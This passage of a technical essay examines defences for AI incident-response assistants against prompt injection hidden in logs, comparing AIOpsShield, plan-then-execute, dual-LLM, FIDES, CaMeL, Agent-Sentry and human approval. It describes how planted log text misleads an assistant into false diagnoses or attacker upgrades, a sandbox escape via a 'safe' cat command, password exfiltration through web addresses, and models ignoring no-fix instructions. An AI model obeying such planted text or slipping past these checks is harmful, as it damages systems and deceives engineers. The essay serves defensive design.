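That result is less independent than it looks, because AIOpsShield finds untrusted fields with the same crawler and request-sending program that AIOpsDoom uses to attack them. A field the program never tries would be missing from both the defence and the test. For example, the program changes only the request headers that the crawler's browser sent, and only the top level of structured input. An attacker could add a header that browsers do not normally send but some servers log. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders can read the application's source code and so should know its inputs better than an attacker. This is a fair point for software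 a company wrote itself, but less so for software it bought.

### The effect on ordinary diagnosis

Replacing text could also make the assistant worse at its job. To measure this, Pasquini and colleagues had the Flash assistant with GPT-4.1 attempt 12 AIOpsLab tasks without any attack, running each three times with the shield and three times without it. Grouped by type of task, the results were:

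| Task | Successes without AIOpsShield | Successes with AIOpsShield |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that there is a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locate the fault | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Analyse its cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repair it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

One failure in 36 runs could easily be chance, as the researchers point out. But the assistant failed every attempt to analyse a cause, with or without the shield, so the test could not show whether the shield makes such analysis harder. All 12 tasks also involved just two faults, a wrong port number and an unregistered database account, neither of which depends on what a visitor typed.

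### Where the assumptions fail

AIOpsShield assumes that engineers can list the telemetry formats in advance, that software can split the records into fields, and that diagnosis rarely needs users' text.

An application's own log messages mostly have known formats, since programmers wrote their fixed wording. A list of these formats goes out of date when an upgrade changes a message, so engineers would need to repeat the setup after each release. The list may also lack rare errors that the setup never triggered.

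No fixed list of templates can cover shell output, because the assistant can combine commands in endless ways. Suppose it runs a command that extracts the ten most common user names in failed logins and prints them with counts. The output omits the words "User:" and "is not registered" that surrounded each name in the log, so no template matches, and a sentence planted as a user name reaches the model in full. The harness could prevent this by running such commands on a copy of the log in which it has already replaced the names.

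That does not help with a list of files or running programs, where the names come straight from the machine. Each command would need its own parser that treats every name as untrusted. The harness would also have to withhold the output of any command without a parser, whereas AIOpsShield passes on whatever matches no template. Withholding is safer, but it would limit the assistant to commands that have parsers.

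Even a known format can be hard to split into fields. If the harness shortens a long line before checking it, the closing words may be missing and the template will not match, so the harness has to replace names before it shortens the line. A line break inside a user name could also prevent a match if the application logged it unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues accept that some records may have no structure a template can capture. AIOpsShield also does not protect against a malicious tool that feeds text directly to the assistant.

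### When the user's input causes the fault

Users' text sometimes causes the problem. Suppose a customer named O'Brien gets an error every time he opens his account because the page mishandles the apostrophe. If his name is replaced with User#31 in the log, the assistant can work out that only this user gets the error, but it can't see the apostrophe that would explain why.

The harness can recover some of this information by examining the original text with ordinary code and passing on only typed results. It could report that User#31's name has seven characters, including an apostrophe, and that no name in the successful requests contains an apostrophe. The assistant can then suggest testing a name with one. When investigating the 404s, a program could compare the requested addresses with the website's signed release and return only a count, so the model never has to read the addresses.

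This only works for properties that somebody thought to measure. If a page fails on one unusual combination of characters, an engineer may have to read the original request.

Security investigations depend much more on text written by outsiders. The malicious entries in *Poisoning the Watchtower* carried database commands and other attacks in the same kinds of fields as the planted text, so replacing those fields would have removed the evidence of the attack along with the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against security assistants too, but their defence would be harder to apply there. A security team could have ordinary code check the original fields for known attack patterns and pass the results to the model, while an analyst reads any entry the code cannot classify.

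## Limiting what a diagnosis can change

Some text from outsiders will reach the model despite every filter. If the planted sentence about web-2 gets through and leads the assistant to misdiagnose the server as needing an upgrade from the attacker's address, the harm depends on what the assistant can change.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action that could damage the system or its surroundings.

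### Separate permissions for reading, proposing and repairing

An operator can apply this rule by dividing the work among three accounts:

- **Reading:** this account can read logs, configuration files and process lists, and cannot write to the machine.
- **Proposing:** this account can add a repair form to a queue and do nothing else.
- **Repairing:** this account can change machines. It belongs to an ordinary program, the executor, which acts only on forms that have passed every check.

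The model works through the first two accounts and never holds the credentials of the third. If it tries to install the attacker's upgrade, the operating system blocks it. An instruction not to apply fixes works only while the model obeys it, and Llama 3.3 often disobeyed in LogJack. Many written rules rely on the model's obedience alone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that programmers write for agents, in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

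Some harnesses give the model a full shell and a list of "safe" reading commands that it may run without approval. *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* (Willison, March 2026) describes an agent that ran an attacker's program through a command beginning with cat, which normally just prints a file and was on the agent's safe list. A program's name does not determine what the whole command line will do. The find command searches for files, but it can also run another program on each file it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving agents a purpose-built search tool instead. Account permissions are more reliable than a list of names because they block the write itself, whichever program attempts it.

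Read-only access can still leak secrets. If the assistant can read a configuration file containing a database password and can also request any web address, a planted instruction could lead it to send the password to the attacker's server as part of a web address. The reading account therefore needs limits on network access too. The harness can run connection tests instead.

### Fixing the plan before reading

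In the pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. In their example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

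The plan for diagnosing the 404s might be to count errors on both servers, read the installed and running versions, and write a report. The planted sentence could not add an upgrade to that plan, but it could still put a false cause in the report.

The plan also has to specify in advance what each command acts on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to using only find and mv, which moves files. Planted text could still lead it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

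A diagnosis can rarely follow a complete plan written in advance, because the result of one command usually determines the next. An operator can write fixed plans for familiar alerts, but a new kind of fault will need steps that nobody foresaw.

A stricter pattern, the action selector, suits repairs better. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never reads their results, so text in those results cannot affect it. A diagnostic assistant loses this protection because it has to read logs before it chooses. But limiting it to predefined repairs still prevents it from inventing a new one if it is deceived, although it could choose the wrong one.

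### A reader without tools

The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its answer reaches the privileged model in one of two ways:

- **As a typed value**, such as true, 212 or one item from a fixed list.
- **As a named variable** that the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading it. Ordinary software fills in the contents when the tool runs.

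To diagnose the 404s, the privileged model could have the quarantined model classify the fault in the error log as one of five kinds: outdated software, wrong configuration, missing page, overload or unknown. The planted sentence may well make the quarantined model choose "outdated software". That answer is wrong, but it contains no download address, and the privileged model can respond by checking the version.

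Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version with a separate quarantined model for each document. If the harness used a separate model for each log entry, a planted entry could corrupt only the answer about itself. An attacker who can write a thousand entries could still skew a simple count of the answers, so the harness should group entries by sender before it counts them.

### FIDES and CaMeL

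A planner sometimes has to read more than a typed answer, and a tool sometimes needs a value that came from untrusted text. FIDES, a Microsoft system from May 2025, handles these cases by tracking where every value came from. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each piece of data T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Anything the model derives from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy. Before each consequential tool call, ordinary code checks the labels on the decision to call the tool and on the call's arguments. The call fails if the policy requires T and the label is U.

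Reading a single log line would normally make the planner's whole context untrusted and block every later repair. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a variable, or open it, which labels the planner's context untrusted (U) from then on. FIDES also records the type of each answer. A policy can allow an untrusted true-or-false answer to inform a sensitive decision because it carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence, while free text has no such limit.

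Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The table gives results with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
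| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The zeros depend on correct labels, which the test supplied. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no list of attacks to work from and could miss a field. The count also leaves out attacks that changed the agent's text without altering its actions or leaking data, so it would not include an attack that only put a false diagnosis in a report.

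One banking task shows another gap in label checks. The agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious from the amount, which was labeled trusted (T), and changed the password without opening the untrusted subject line. The policy correctly allowed this. The status codes in a web server's log would also be labeled T, so if a visitor caused many 404 errors and the assistant decided to restart a healthy server in response, a label check would not stop it.

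CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter. Its planner turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text while the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL writes these programs in a restricted form of Python and checks where the data in each tool call came from. The paper also warns that features CaMeL inherits from Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A FIDES planner can open a variable and continue with fewer permissions, which a diagnostic assistant would often need to do.

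### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) learns what an agent normally does instead of relying on labels and rules that people wrote in advance. It records where the arguments of each tool call came from and compares new calls with earlier runs. A classifier allows or blocks the clear cases. A list of known values from trusted sources settles some of the rest, and a language model evaluates the others.

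In one Agent-Sentry example, a woman named Lily is a legitimate email recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A list of approved addresses would have to either allow her in both cases or block her in both. Agent-Sentry also checks whether the user asked for an email and whether the address came from the user's request or from text returned by a tool.

Sequeira and Iqbal compared their system with CaMeL and with Progent, which enforces written rules about tools and arguments. All the results below come from their own tests on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

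| System | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 |
| Progent | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry, rules fitted to the test runs | 94.3% | 95.1% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 |

The last row better indicates how Agent-Sentry would perform in use, because an operator cannot fit the rules to attacks that have not happened. The version with a trained classifier allowed only 69.1% of harmless runs on the same benchmarks, which supplied 126 harmless examples. Outages would cause the same difficulty, since a serious one often requires actions that no earlier run contains.

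Agent-Sentry also relies on the model it guards for much of its information about where data came from. It checks the model's reports against the stored text, which Sequeira and Iqbal say reduces the problem but does not remove it. They exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes, and they do not expect to reliably stop a value hidden in ordinary-looking content, such as the attacker's account number on a realistic invoice. A false diagnosis that resembles a normal error message is hard to stop for the same reason.

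### One repair from proposal to measurement

The evidence on web-2 suggests that it has nginx 1.28.0 on its disk and is still running 1.26.3. Restarting nginx would load the approved version, but the old entry would stay in the machine's measurement log, so signed evidence could not confirm the change. The assistant therefore proposes rebooting the whole machine, which starts a new log. The proposal goes through six steps:

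1. **Typed proposal.** The assistant fills in a form with an action from a menu (reboot), a target from the company's list of machines (web-2), the records that support it, and the expected result, a measurement log that lists only nginx 1.28.0. The form has no field for a command or a web address.
2. **Check against signed state.** A program confirms that 1.28.0 is the approved version and that a fresh signed inventory lists it on web-2's disk. If the inventory had expired, the harness would request a new one before going on.
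3. **Policy decision.** Fixed rules decide whether to refuse the reboot, allow it or ask an engineer. They require that web-1 is answering visitors, that nobody has declared a freeze on changes, and that web-2 has not rebooted in the past day. In this company, every reboot of a public server also needs an engineer's approval.
4. **Approval.** An engineer reviews the form and the records and approves it. The approval contains the form's hash, works once and expires after 30 minutes, so nobody can reuse it for a different repair.
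5. **Execution.** The executor repeats the second and third steps, because web-1 could have failed while the engineer was reading. It then sends all visitors to web-1 and reboots web-2.
6. **Fresh measurement.** The harness requests a new attestation with a new nonce. If the verdict is valid and the log lists only 1.28.0, the harness tests several pages and lets visitors return to web-2. Otherwise it reports a failed repair and leaves web-2 out of service.

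Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify. They would also let a model extract structured details from text but have a fixed rule decide whether to allow or deny. They cite evidence that repairs that alter files can be undone by restoring a saved copy of the system but not by rewinding the conversation, since deleting a message does not reverse a command's changes to the disk.

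A lower error count would be a poor test of success. In an attack like AIOpsDoom, the outsider causes the 404s and can stop at any time. If he stopped just after the reboot, the errors would disappear and the false diagnosis would seem correct. The sixth step therefore measures the result predicted on the form.

This process would block the planted upgrade. The nearest action on the menu is to install the approved version, and the executor takes the download source from the signed desired-state file. The second step would then reject the form because web-2 already has that version on its disk. Downgrades, another goal of AIOpsDoom, are harder to exclude because they are often the right response to a faulty release. The menu can offer earlier versions as long as the company still approves them.

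An attacker could still trigger a harmless-looking repair at a bad time, such as a reboot that web-2 did not need. The rules on timing and on web-1 limit the damage. If somebody has approved the wrong version, the process will still install it and confirm the result.

### The dispute over policy enforcement

Pasquini and colleagues argue that policy enforcement suits incident response poorly because operators cannot list every action that a new outage might require. The right action also depends on logs that outsiders can write to. Their defence, AIOpsShield, cleans the logs instead.

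The measurements give this objection some support. FIDES lost the most completed tasks in the banking and Slack settings, where about 43% of tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. Sequeira and Iqbal also cite an AgentDyn result in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

Defenders of restricted designs can answer that only changes need to be restricted. In the reboot example, the assistant could run any read-only command in any order, and the rules applied only when it filled in a form. When no action on the menu fits, the assistant can describe the fault to an engineer, who makes the change by hand, so the restriction delays an unusual repair but doesn't prevent it.

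This approach is less secure than a strict FIDES policy, which would block the proposal because the assistant has read untrusted text by the time it fills in the form. The six-step process lets the attacker influence which repair the assistant suggests, and relies on the menu and the signed state to limit the harm from a bad suggestion. This tradeoff seems reasonable for most companies, because an assistant that could not act on anything it had read in a log would be little use for repairs.

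Restricting changes does not make the report more accurate, and an engineer who believes a false diagnosis can still carry out the attacker's repair by hand. AIOpsShield addresses the problem of false diagnoses, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

Tenet Security takes a third approach, using software that monitors the agent as it runs. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) describes the software as simulation technology that predicts and blocks harmful actions.

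Monitoring can cover actions that nobody thought to put on a menu, but it also has to tell harmful repairs from sound ones. Installing a harmful upgrade looks much like installing a sound one unless the monitor checks the source against something like the signed desired state. In published tests, Agent-Sentry still missed about 7% of attacks on new runs, which suggests that monitoring is useful as an extra layer rather than the only defense.

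### What an engineer's approval adds

Companies often rely on human approval to catch whatever the software misses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide a harmful command among harmless-looking ones. An engineer who has accepted fifty sound proposals in a row is also likely to read the next one less carefully.

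Fewer approval requests should help. PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, tells the planner about the security rules so that it can choose a plan that breaks none of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how many approvals each design needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48, FIDES about 19 and PRUDENTIA about 17. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19 and FIDES 37, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

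These counts assume that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one, so they measure how much review the designs require but not how well people do it. Kolluri and colleagues also note that label checks cannot catch a model's misreadings, so a company may still want a person to review a repair that passes every check.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Endorsing a log would be risky, because an engineer who endorsed one containing the planted sentence would turn the false diagnosis into trusted data, and every later action based on it would pass the label check. In diagnosis, approving one specific repair is safer.

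A persuasive false diagnosis is dangerous even for an attentive reviewer. The assistant may have added true details, such as the server's real version number, and an engineer who checks those will find that they are correct. The approval page can make the deception easier to spot in three ways:

- The harness writes the page from its stored records and puts the assistant's explanation last.
- It shows signed facts separately from text that an outsider could have written, and names the source of each. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and origins in this way.
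- It states which test links the proposed cause to the symptom. For the planted diagnosis, this line would read "none".

Some decisions should not be available on the approval page. If an engineer could add a new download source there with one click, an attacker could get one added with a single convincing report. Adding a source should require a change to the signed desired-state file, which a second person reviews without the assistant's report in front of them.

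If an engineer needs to make a change that the rules forbid during a serious outage, they can log in with a personal emergency account, make the change by hand and leave a record of it. The assistant's permissions stay the same, so an attacker who plants text during the outage cannot exploit the exception.
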